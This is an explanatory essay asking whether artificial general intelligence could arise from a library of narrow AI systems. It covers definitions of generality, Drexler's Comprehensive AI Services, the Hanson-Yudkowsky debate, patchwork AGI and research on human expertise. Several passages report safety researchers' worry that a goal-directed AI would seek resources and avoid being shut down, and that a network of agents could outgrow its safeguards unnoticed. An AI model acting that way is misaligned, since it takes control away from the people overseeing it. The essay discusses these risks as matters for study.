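# Could artificial general intelligence be built as a library of narrow AI systems?

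## What would a library of narrow AI systems be, and what counts as general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Most discussion of AGI is about a single system with one broad ability. Several writers have instead proposed building AGI from narrow AI systems, each good at one kind of task. They argue that enough of these systems, properly connected, would together amount to a general intelligence. Whether they are right depends on how the systems connect and on what a system has to do to count as general.

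### Specialists, general models and the parts of a library

A narrow AI system, or specialist, handles one bounded kind of task. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

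A general model is a single trained model that can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. A large language model, for example, can draft a contract, translate a letter or write a computer program, depending on what the user types. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a clear trend from specialised systems such as Deep Blue towards general ones. The line between narrow and general is not sharp. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every cognitive task that humans perform.

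General models can also benefit from transfer, which means doing better at one task because of what they learned on another, just as someone who speaks Spanish picks up Italian quickly. If a chess engine and a translation program share no parts, improving one does not improve the other.

Each specialist in a library is a component that a larger system calls through defined inputs and outputs. The library is the set of components available to that larger system. A router decides which component receives a given task. A coordinator also splits the task, calls components in order, checks their results and combines them.

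*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of coordination in which a user wants a financial analysis report that no single component can produce. The coordinator has one component find market news and company filings, a second extract revenue and income figures from the filings, and a third run code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then writes up the results. A plain router would have searched the library for a component that produces financial reports and found none.

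### Two readings of "general"

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin later published. The book's definition required an AGI to handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and also to learn how to deal with new problems that it knew nothing about when its makers built it. Later writers have often kept only one of these two requirements.

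On the coverage reading, a system is general if it performs a wide enough range of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI this way, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tomašev and colleagues also use a coverage definition: a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. On the learning reading, a system is general if it can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, whatever it can do at the outset. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published definitions along two axes. One is this contrast between doing tasks and learning to do them. The other is scope: anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the important part of either.

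This split is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) finds the coverage idea in Marvin Minsky's 1968 description of AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. He contrasts this with a view that goes back to John McCarthy, that the machine must do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

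Some definitions of general intelligence that look like lists of tasks include learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten equally weighted abilities, including solving novel problems on the spot and storing new information for the long term. In the paper's 2025 evaluation, GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on long-term storage. A library of finished specialist systems would have the same kind of gap, because no number of existing skills amounts to the ability to retain something new. Generality can therefore be read as pure coverage of tasks only where the list leaves learning out.

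Both readings make sense only if the tasks are limited in some way. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner that does well on some problems must do badly on others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this that any claim to general learning assumes some distribution of tasks. For AGI, the usual choice is the tasks that matter to people.

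### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter condensed many earlier definitions into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
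- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
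- Υ, the result, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2 to the power −K(μ) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below an almost trivial program that records how much reward each action has earned and usually repeats the best one, because that program gains a little in a huge number of simple environments. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, since no algorithm computes K for every case.

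The formula adds up an agent's performance across environments, so it seems to measure coverage. It doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so a library is eligible. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite library that handled enough of the simplest environments could in principle come close to the highest possible score. But the agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, and some part of the library would have to work that out from observations and rewards. That is a form of learning, so a library can be general on this measure only if its router or coordinator learns.

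### Chollet's measure

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can produce skill by writing their own knowledge of a task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on file and returns the stored response. Given enough stored situations, it could master any video game without becoming better prepared for anything else.

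He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In a slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

T is a task, θ the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p is its probability. In the fraction, P, for priors, is the share of the solution the system already contains before training. E, which here means experience rather than a set of environments, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. GD, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still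 missing when the system's starting state is combined with the simplest program adequate for the training examples. A system scores well if it generalises far beyond its training examples with little prior knowledge and little experience.

A library of finished narrow systems scores close to zero. If it covers a task, it already contains the solution, so P is close to 1 and GD is close to 0. For a task it doesn't cover, no training produces a solution, so the sum has no terms. Adding more systems changes neither result. Chollet attributes the intelligence in such a case to the engineers who wrote the programs.

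That verdict depends on Chollet's definition, which he does not present as the only correct one. He accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the task is all anyone wants. Goldfeder and colleagues, who share his emphasis on adaptation, argue that a measure tied to human tasks should not be called "general". They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments.

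### Task 1,001

An invented example shows how much the two readings can differ. A library of 1,000 specialists performs each of its 1,000 tasks perfectly. A rival system can do only 700 of those tasks, but it can learn a new one from twenty worked examples. On a test of 100 tasks drawn at random from the list, the library scores 100 and the rival scores about 70. A customer then needs a system to read the handwriting in a nineteenth-century ship's log, which is not on the list. The library's closest component, which reads modern bank cheques, produces nonsense. The rival learns to do the task from twenty transcribed pages.

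The library is more general if generality means coverage, while the rival is more general if it means learning. A company that only needed those 1,000 tasks done would be right to choose the library. How much the difference matters elsewhere depends on how often new tasks come up. If each step of a fifty-step project has an independent 1% chance of being one that no component can handle, the project has about a 40% chance of including at least one such step.

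The example also bears on how to test a library. Chollet argues that a benchmark measures skills rather than general ability if developers know its tasks in advance, however many tasks it contains. Burnell and colleagues accordingly recommend using tasks that developers have not seen, and testing the whole system, with its built-in tools and modules, instead of trying to isolate a core model. A library can therefore be tested as a single system, though they concede that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better equipment around it, much as a person does with a calculator.

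It also matters who did the learning. If an engineer hears about the ship's log and spends a month on a new component, the library can do task 1,001, but only because the engineer learned it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, counts demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments as part of what it takes to adapt to a new task. General models also rely on human work. Kriuk (2026), in the monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, points out that people still choose the prompts, extra training and reference material that fit such a model to a new job.

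### Four versions of the proposal

The simplest version is a fixed library, in which a router sends each task to one existing component. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a function in which the router assigns each input a number from 1 to K and the component with that number supplies the answer. Such a system can do no more than its components can, and it does worse when the router picks the wrong one.

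In a composable library, components also work in chains or other combinations. Liao and colleagues extend their model to networks in which some agents' outputs become other agents' inputs, without loops. Such a library can perform more tasks than it has components. For example, a library of 1,000 components might perform a 1,001st task by running component 12 and then component 640. The 1,000 components make 999,000 ordered pairs, but most are useless because, for instance, a translation program can't use a chess move as input. The system therefore needs a coordinator to find the useful pairs. Combining components does not help when a task includes a step that no component performs.

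In a library run by a general model, the coordinator is a system such as a large language model, which calls the specialists as tools. It can interpret requests that nobody anticipated and do some of the steps that no specialist covers. This design also weakens the claim that general intelligence can be built from narrow systems, because a sceptic can reply that the generality came from the model and that the library only made the model faster or more accurate.

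When a growing library meets a task it cannot handle, it builds a new component by training a model or writing a program. Chollet distinguishes a "skill program", which performs one task, from the system that generates skill programs, and he calls the generating system intelligent. A growing library contains both, so it can do well on the learning reading, provided it builds components without much help and from modest amounts of data. If it builds each component from scratch, with no transfer from those it already has, it will learn slowly however large it becomes.

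Real proposals can mix these versions. Tomašev and colleagues use "patchwork AGI" to mean general ability that arises from a group of AI agents, none of which is general alone. The agents pass each task to the most skilled agent, break up tasks that no single agent can manage, and may do this without a central coordinator.

An argument against one version of the library may not apply to another. If generality means the ability to learn new tasks, then task 1,001, for which the library has no component, is a serious problem for a fixed library. It is a smaller problem for a composable library, and hardly a problem for one that can build the missing component in an hour. The objection that the library relies on a general model doesn't apply to a fixed library with a simple router, but it can be raised against a growing library, because the part that builds the components may already be general.

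## Who has proposed this route, and what did they claim?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known early form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He argued that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to need a mind of its own. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on three others: one to start the tower, one to add blocks and one to decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks depends on others to find a block, grasp it and put it in place. To an onlooker, the agents together seem to know how to build a tower, even though none of them knows what a tower is.

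Minsky thought that no single principle explains intelligence and that its power comes from the variety of its parts. His society of agents is a composable library that also grows, because a child acquires new agents, including some that manage the old ones. But he was describing how human minds might work, and his agents develop together inside one head, whereas a chess engine and a translation program are built by separate teams with no plan to combine them. Minsky's theory makes it plausible that a general intelligence could have mindless parts, which is a weaker claim than that separately built parts would form a general intelligence.

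### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not keep up. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to come from many separate tools and their makers. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

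Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group with a few deep insights could ever get far ahead of everyone else, it should have been this one. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

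Hanson took a similar view of knowledge. He defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he found it plausible that, as Lenat argued, AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing. He suggested replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would pass such a test, but Cyc would lose nearly everything. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

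Large language models have since shown each of them to be partly right. The models inherited a vast body of human content, as Hanson said an AI would have to, but they got it by training on raw text, which is close to a method he had dismissed as "pure fantasy".

In the post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson expected, though he warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson. There would be a large and diverse population of AI systems, each at least as good as people in its own field, but none able to do everything. They would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy would improve together. This is a composable library coordinated by a market.

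Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. He thought any human ability depended on many specialised parts of the brain, each passing information to the next. A system that did biology research as people do it would therefore need machinery that could also do other jobs. He compared a system that could do only biology research to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. Chess was an exception, because Deep Blue played it in an inhuman, specialised way. His prediction looks good for open-ended research, which AI developers now mostly approach with general models, but weaker for well-defined research problems such as predicting the shape of a protein, where specialised systems have done very well.

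His other objection was that AI systems cannot easily exchange what they have learned. If two systems see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Sharing is hard even between two copies of the same program, and harder between programs with different designs. In 2008 a programmer could obtain a database of chess games, but not the understanding that another program had gained from studying them. Yudkowsky concluded that each system would have to do its own learning and that improvements to one system would not spread to others.

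Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on shared standards. He argued that groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

Companies eventually released standards for connecting AI systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) gives models a common way to call outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (2025) lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. Tomašev and colleagues call such protocols a "critical enabler" of patchwork AGI and suggest that they may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. Language models trained on human writing can also communicate in ordinary text, so two of them can discuss an apple without anyone having designed a language for them.

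These interfaces, however, pass requests and results between systems without transferring the underlying skill. A language model that gets a move from a chess engine does not become better at chess. This is enough for a composable library, where one component only needs to be able to use another's output, but not for a growing library meant to learn new tasks faster by building on its components' existing skills.

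Adapting existing models comes closer to answering Yudkowsky. Developers now routinely take a model that someone else has trained and adjust it for a new job, so they do import learned content ready-made. Most of this sharing has happened among systems deliberately built on the same design, an exception Yudkowsky had allowed for. But learned content has become easy to exchange mainly among specialized models that began as copies of a general one.

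### Would the market prefer specialists?

A bolder argument than Hanson's is that even if someone built a general system, the best specialised system for each task would outperform it. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computing has developed in the same way. A century ago, doing arithmetic in one's head was a sign of intelligence. Machines then took over arithmetic, bookkeeping and typesetting one at a time, without needing general intelligence.

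This is an argument for a fixed library in which the customer acts as the router and buys whichever machine does the job best. It is persuasive for common, well-defined jobs. But the division of labour among people works partly because the workers are not narrow. An accountant can read an unexpected letter, notice that a client is in trouble or retrain when the tax system changes. A general system also doesn't have to beat the specialists, because it can use them. A language model that calls a calculator gets the calculator's accuracy with little extra computation. The argument also doesn't cover new tasks, for which nobody has yet built a specialist.

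### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed version of the proposal. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Writers on advanced AI had typically imagined a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better. Drexler thought they had modelled AI on the human mind without good reason. He proposed starting from what people want AI systems to do, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

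Drexler uses "service" to mean a bounded task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. His main example is translation, in which a system takes in a text, returns another text and is then finished. The system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology to translate well. But if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler's specialists can therefore have far more knowledge than Deep Blue had, as long as their tasks remain narrow.

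In Drexler's proposal, complex services use simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. He suggests matching tasks with services by representing both as points in a mathematical space and choosing services that lie near the task. A new task can be matched in the same way to services that develop new services, so the library grows.

Much of his argument rests on the automation of AI research, for which his reasoning is short:

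1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate AI research and development.

Better AI would then speed up the work of making better AI. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training methods. People still had to decide what the search should cover, and Drexler expected the field to depend on human insight for some time. The first premise is a big assumption, as Drexler acknowledges by calling it a hypothesis. If some research tasks prove hard to automate, people will remain part of the process and set its pace.

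No system in this process has to modify itself. A separate group of services designs, trains and tests a new translator, which then replaces the old one. Drexler thought this separation would also make learning more efficient, because a development service can pool the experience of every copy in use. For instance, developers of self-driving cars could learn from millions of miles of driving a day, while a human driver learns mostly from their own driving.

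Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which is close to the learning reading of "general". In his model this ability belongs to the whole collection of services, so if the collection were given the ship's log of task 1,001, it would build the missing component itself. He imagines a coordinated pool of AI resources that can do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss tasks with people, design spacecraft and automate the development of its own successors. He thinks most people would be inclined to call such a pool general, even if nothing in it resembled a mind.

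Agents are optional in this scheme. Some customers will want a system that acts in the world over a long period, and the development services can build one. Drexler saw little reason to build an agent that rewrites itself without limit, because the services would already provide whatever people wanted from it.

Drexler also thought services would be safer. Many AI safety researchers worry that an agent with long-term goals will try to gain resources and avoid being shut down, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. A service that only has to finish a translation does not need to do either. Services can also check each other, for example when one proposes a design and another looks for flaws in it. Drexler argued that a system of competing services need not behave like a single agent with a single plan. Developers could test each service before releasing it and control what information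 it receives, even without understanding its inner workings.

Drexler did not claim that this would remove the danger. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent or give new powers to people who mean harm. He also wanted more research into how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### The case for combining the services

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, agreed with part of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He also expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought powerful services would be harder to make safe individually, while weak ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

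First, Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. He allowed that a general system could have parts, but argued that the best parts might be ones the system learned for itself, with roles that people could not specify or even understand. Drexler's safety argument needs parts with known jobs. Ngo pointed out that without that condition, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

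Ngo also observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services for law, medicine and management all need to understand language and other people's intentions, building that understanding once would take less work than building it three times. A combined system that could also learn new tasks quickly would save even more work, and it would look much like an ordinary AGI. He also thought that whatever combined the services would itself need a broad understanding of the world. This objection depends on whether the coordinating part must already be general.

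Hanson (2019) sided with Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, comparing the dispute to the old question of when a company should make something itself and when it should buy it from someone else. Companies tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller suppliers tend to be more efficient. Many people once expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and Hanson thought Drexler's critics were making a similar mistake about software. He accepted that the machine-learning systems of the time had less visible structure than the ones they replaced, but he expected systems of much wider scope to need more structure.

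The comparison with firms shows that the disagreement is about how much knowledge the services need in common. Separate services make sense if each can do its job without much of the knowledge that the others need. If most of them need the same knowledge, and producing it takes a lot of resources, it is more efficient to produce it in one place.

### Foundation models and Drexler's reassessment

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and he said little in it about what people now call foundation models. These are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This approach gives different services a common base of knowledge and changes the economics that Drexler seemed to assume.

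Some invented prices show how. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a specialist from scratch. A foundation model costs $2 billion, but adapting it to each task then costs only $10 million. In millions of dollars, the costs of covering *n* tasks are:

$$\text{separate specialists} = 100n \qquad\qquad \text{shared model} = 2{,}000 + 10n$$

Separate specialists are cheaper than the shared model only for up to 22 tasks. At 100 tasks, the specialists cost $10 billion and the shared model $3 billion. Adding another task to the shared model costs a tenth as much as building another specialist.

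If real costs follow this pattern, many tasks could be automated in quick succession once someone has paid for the base model, rather than gradually, one by one. Only a few companies could afford to build such models. A flaw in one could also appear in every service built on it, which weakens Drexler's hope that independent services would catch each other's mistakes.

Specialized models are still useful because a large general model can be expensive to run. A company that translates millions of documents may prefer a smaller model trained for that job. But such a model usually begins with general training.

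Drexler revisited his report four years after publishing it. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He thought his account of how AI would develop still fitted the facts quite well, since developers adapted their models to particular roles and linked them to other tools.

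Drexler conceded more about agents. He had argued in the report that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought that language models had significantly weakened that argument, without settling the question, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed. Language models could also imitate people with all kinds of goals, including dangerous ones, so he no longer found his earlier points about agents very reassuring. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful, unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones.

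These changes bring Drexler's proposal closer to a library run by a general model. It is still a serious proposal for organising AI systems, but it offers much less support for the claim that general ability can come from parts that were narrow to begin with.

### Networks, managers and swarms

Other proposals are about how the components would find and use each other. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, co-founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a decentralised marketplace for AI services. Developers offer services on the network, and the services can call and pay one another. For example, a program that summarises documents could buy a translation of one written in Portuguese. Goertzel hoped that general intelligence might eventually emerge from the network as a whole. The network is a composable library with no central coordinator, and it can grow as developers add services.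 Payment gives developers a reason to make their services available to others, but each service still needs a way to choose which others to call and to check whether their answers are reliable.

In a simpler design, one system acts as a manager and assigns work to expert systems. The release of ChatGPT made this easy to picture. ChatGPT at first made mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers and often suggested illegal chess moves, but connecting it to a calculation program and a chess engine could fix both problems without retraining it. A manager could also produce a video, which no single model could do well at the time, by having one system write the script, another read it aloud and a third make the pictures.

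This arrangement might last because it is efficient. Few people train themselves to multiply large numbers in their heads, because they have calculators. A very capable general system might likewise use a chess engine instead of learning to play at that level. The manager need not be the best at anything, just as the head of an engineering team need not be its best engineer. In such examples, though, the manager is usually a language model, so a general model runs the library. A fixed division of work may also prevent the system from finding a better method that spans several components.

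Mohammed Gharbawi, who works in the Bank of England's Fintech Hub, suggests in *The gathering swarm* (August 2025) that general intelligence could emerge from many interacting agents, each specialised in a narrow task, with no manager coordinating them and no one designing the whole. The post appeared on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog, and gives his own views, not necessarily those of the Bank. He compares such a system to ants, which coordinate complex work by leaving chemical trails, and to the brain, in which no single neuron is intelligent. He adds that a distributed system would be easier to repair and update, since one part could fail or change without stopping the others.

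These analogies show that a group can do what its members cannot, but not that a group of narrow AI systems would become general. An ant colony is very good at the limited set of tasks it evolved to do. Neurons form a general intelligence only when they are connected in particular ways, and explaining those connections is the hard part.

His AI examples have a similar weakness. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, trained its agents against one another, but a single agent played each match, and all of them played the same game. AutoGPT repeatedly calls a general language model. Gharbawi says that his examples lack the agency and intentionality needed for general intelligence, and he offers them only as a conceptual foundation.

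The patchwork hypothesis, which Tomašev and colleagues published in December 2025, has a stronger economic basis. They are safety researchers who want less to recommend this route than to warn that AGI might arrive by it without anyone planning it or noticing at once. They argue that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would therefore support many kinds of specialised agents, and much of the progress would come from better ways of directing work among them. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents, with people mainly directing and checking the work.

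They also argue that such an economy might work better than a human organisation, because agents can exchange information very quickly and many may be copies of the same base model, which would make conflicts less likely. One coordinator could also deal directly with every agent, without layers of management. How fast the network grows would depend on what it costs to put agents to work. It will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but if shared standards make this easy, it could grow faster than the safeguards around it. A better coordinator could also bring a sudden jump in ability, even if none of the agents had changed.

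The economic argument is a good reason to expect many specialised agents, but a weaker reason to expect that together they will be general, because markets supply what customers will pay for. For example, a thousand companies might build agents to process invoices while nobody builds one to read old ships' logs.

The claim that a network might reach AGI before any single agent does also depends on how capable single agents are. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by observing that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. The leading agents can now complete much longer tasks. The more a single agent can do, the less likely a patchwork is to be the first system that counts as AGI, although cheap specialists could still do much of the work afterwards.

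## Is human intelligence itself a collection of specialised skills?

People are the one undisputed example of general intelligence. If the human mind were a large store of narrow skills, it would be hard to deny that a machine built the same way could be general. Two recent papers disagree about whether the mind is like that. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on how far a skill learned on one problem helps with another.

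According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a gifted mathematician is clearly not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". The paper defines intelligence as doing "more with less", which means solving many problems with a few compact ideas that can be adapted to new cases by small changes. Its example is the inverse square law, by which a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists use this law for gravity, electric charge and sound. The paper describes a calculator as doing "more with more", since it contains many efficient methods but can't see a likeness between two of them or turn one into something new.

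By this standard a fixed library isn't intelligent, however large it grows, because every new ability costs another component.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Kilov (2026) replies that the standard would also rule out most of what people do. In his view, human experts have mostly accumulated a great many patterns, each tied to a narrow field. If that counts as intelligence in people, then to be consistent we must also count a machine made of millions of specialised modules as intelligent. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts" because its areas of great competence are only weakly connected.

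### The general and the tumour

Kilov's first piece of evidence is a classic set of experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

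Some students had first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general sent small groups down many roads to arrive at the same time. A reader who sees the connection can use the same approach to solve the medical problem.

| What the students had | How many found the solution |
|---|---|
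| No story | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| The story, memorised with two irrelevant ones, and no hint | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| The story, memorised alone, and no hint | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| The story, memorised with two irrelevant ones, and a hint | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| The story in front of them, and a hint | 76% of 47 |
| The story, a hint and an interviewer | 10 of 10, three of them after a further prompt |

The hint said only that an earlier story might help, so the students who had memorised three stories had to work out which one was relevant. Three students in that experiment succeeded without a hint, but probably only one of them had noticed the connection. Across these experiments and a second set from 1983, Pedone (2001) reports a success rate of about 10% with no story and 30% with one, with a hint adding roughly 50 percentage points.

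Kilov concludes that reasoning by analogy is rare and difficult even for people. The experiments support part of this. The students were bad at noticing that they already knew something useful, but nearly all those who got the hint could adapt a plan for moving soldiers to work with rays. In a library, the failure to notice would be a routing failure, because the library would contain the right component but the router wouldn't call it. A fixed library also couldn't adapt the plan as the students did, so someone would have to rebuild it.

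The follow-up experiments also favour Krakauer's view. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people who had drawn a better general principle from the stories were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after a hint. A compact principle was easier to apply to a new subject than a set of details about an army.

Kilov's example from mathematics is stronger. Laura Novick and Keith Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about arranging garden plants by finding a least common multiple, then gave them problems about marching bands and packets of cookies that could be solved the same way. Even when the experimenters told them which numbers in the two problems corresponded, only 50 to 68% succeeded. Kilov infers that using an analogy takes knowledge of the new subject as well as a general idea. That seems right, so people who do "more with less" still need to know a good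 deal about each subject.

### How narrow is expertise?

Kilov then turns to experts, who might be expected to grasp the deep principles of their field. The best-known evidence comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players, from novice to master, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. Stronger players remember far more of a position from a real game, but most of their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. The usual explanation is that a master can recognise perhaps 50,000 familiar groups of pieces, few of which appear on a random board.

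In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled earlier studies and found that experts in several fields still remember scrambled material somewhat better than novices do. This is only a small problem for Kilov, because a random chessboard will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and someone who knows 50,000 groups will spot more of them.

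A study of radiologists found a similar result. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski (1998) had radiologists and laypeople search crowded pictures for hidden targets. The radiologists found no more targets than the laypeople and took longer on average, so years of looking for tumours had not made them better at this kind of search.

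Other work on vision is more mixed. The review *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* finds wide support for the view that skill at reading medical images is specific to those images. But *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, which introduced a test of spotting nodules in chest X-rays, found signs that a general visual ability may help with that task. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, found that experts in medical images were less easily fooled by visual illusions, so some of what they had learned applied outside their work.

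The evidence on surgeons is weaker than Kilov suggests. He cites *Attempted establishment of proficiency levels for laparoscopic performance on a national scale* (Van Sickle, Ritter and colleagues, 2007), which tested surgeons on a keyhole-surgery simulator. According to Kilov, earlier practice on the simulator predicted the surgeons' scores, but years of surgical practice and number of operations did not. However, every volunteer had already performed more than 100 such operations, so the study can't show whether experienced surgeons would score higher than beginners.

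He also cites *Randomized controlled trial of virtual reality simulator training* (Park, MacRae and colleagues, 2007) because only two of the simulator's eight measures matched expert ratings of real performance. That is a fault in the simulator's scoring. The trial's main result is evidence for the opposite conclusion, that skill can transfer. The 12 trainee doctors who had practised colonoscopy on the simulator did better on live patients than the 12 who had not, although the trial was small and the difference only just significant.

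Expertise can even make people less flexible. Kilov describes a study in which researchers made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, and the better players found it harder to adapt. His earlier paper, *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2021), gives other cases. In one, chess players solved four puzzles with the same trick. On a fifth puzzle, the stronger players used the trick again and missed a better solution that weaker players found. Kilov compares an expert's knowledge to a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife does because it is shaped only for that job.

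### From narrow experts to a general machine

Kilov is largely right that high-level skill is narrow, but it doesn't follow that a large enough set of narrow skills would be a general intelligence.

One difficulty is that experts still have ordinary abilities to use outside their speciality. The radiologists searching for Waldo did about as well as laypeople because they could still search a picture in the ordinary way. A program that detects retinal disease has no such ability, and given the same picture it would return a meaningless diagnosis. Most of Kilov's experiments compare experts with novices, so they measure only what expertise adds to the abilities both groups share.

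Narrow expertise is also compatible with a general ability to acquire expertise. A heart surgeon may be unable to do a tax return, but the same person could have trained as an accountant. *Visual-spatial ability correlates with efficiency of hand motion and successful surgical performance* reports that dental students' scores on spatial tests correlated between 0.40 and 0.73 with their performance on a complex surgical procedure. Among trainee and senior surgeons there was no significant correlation, and the surgeons had no better spatial ability than the students, though they operated much better. A broad ability seems to help beginners, while practice matters more later. Someone who studied only senior surgeons would miss how the broad ability had helped them earlier.

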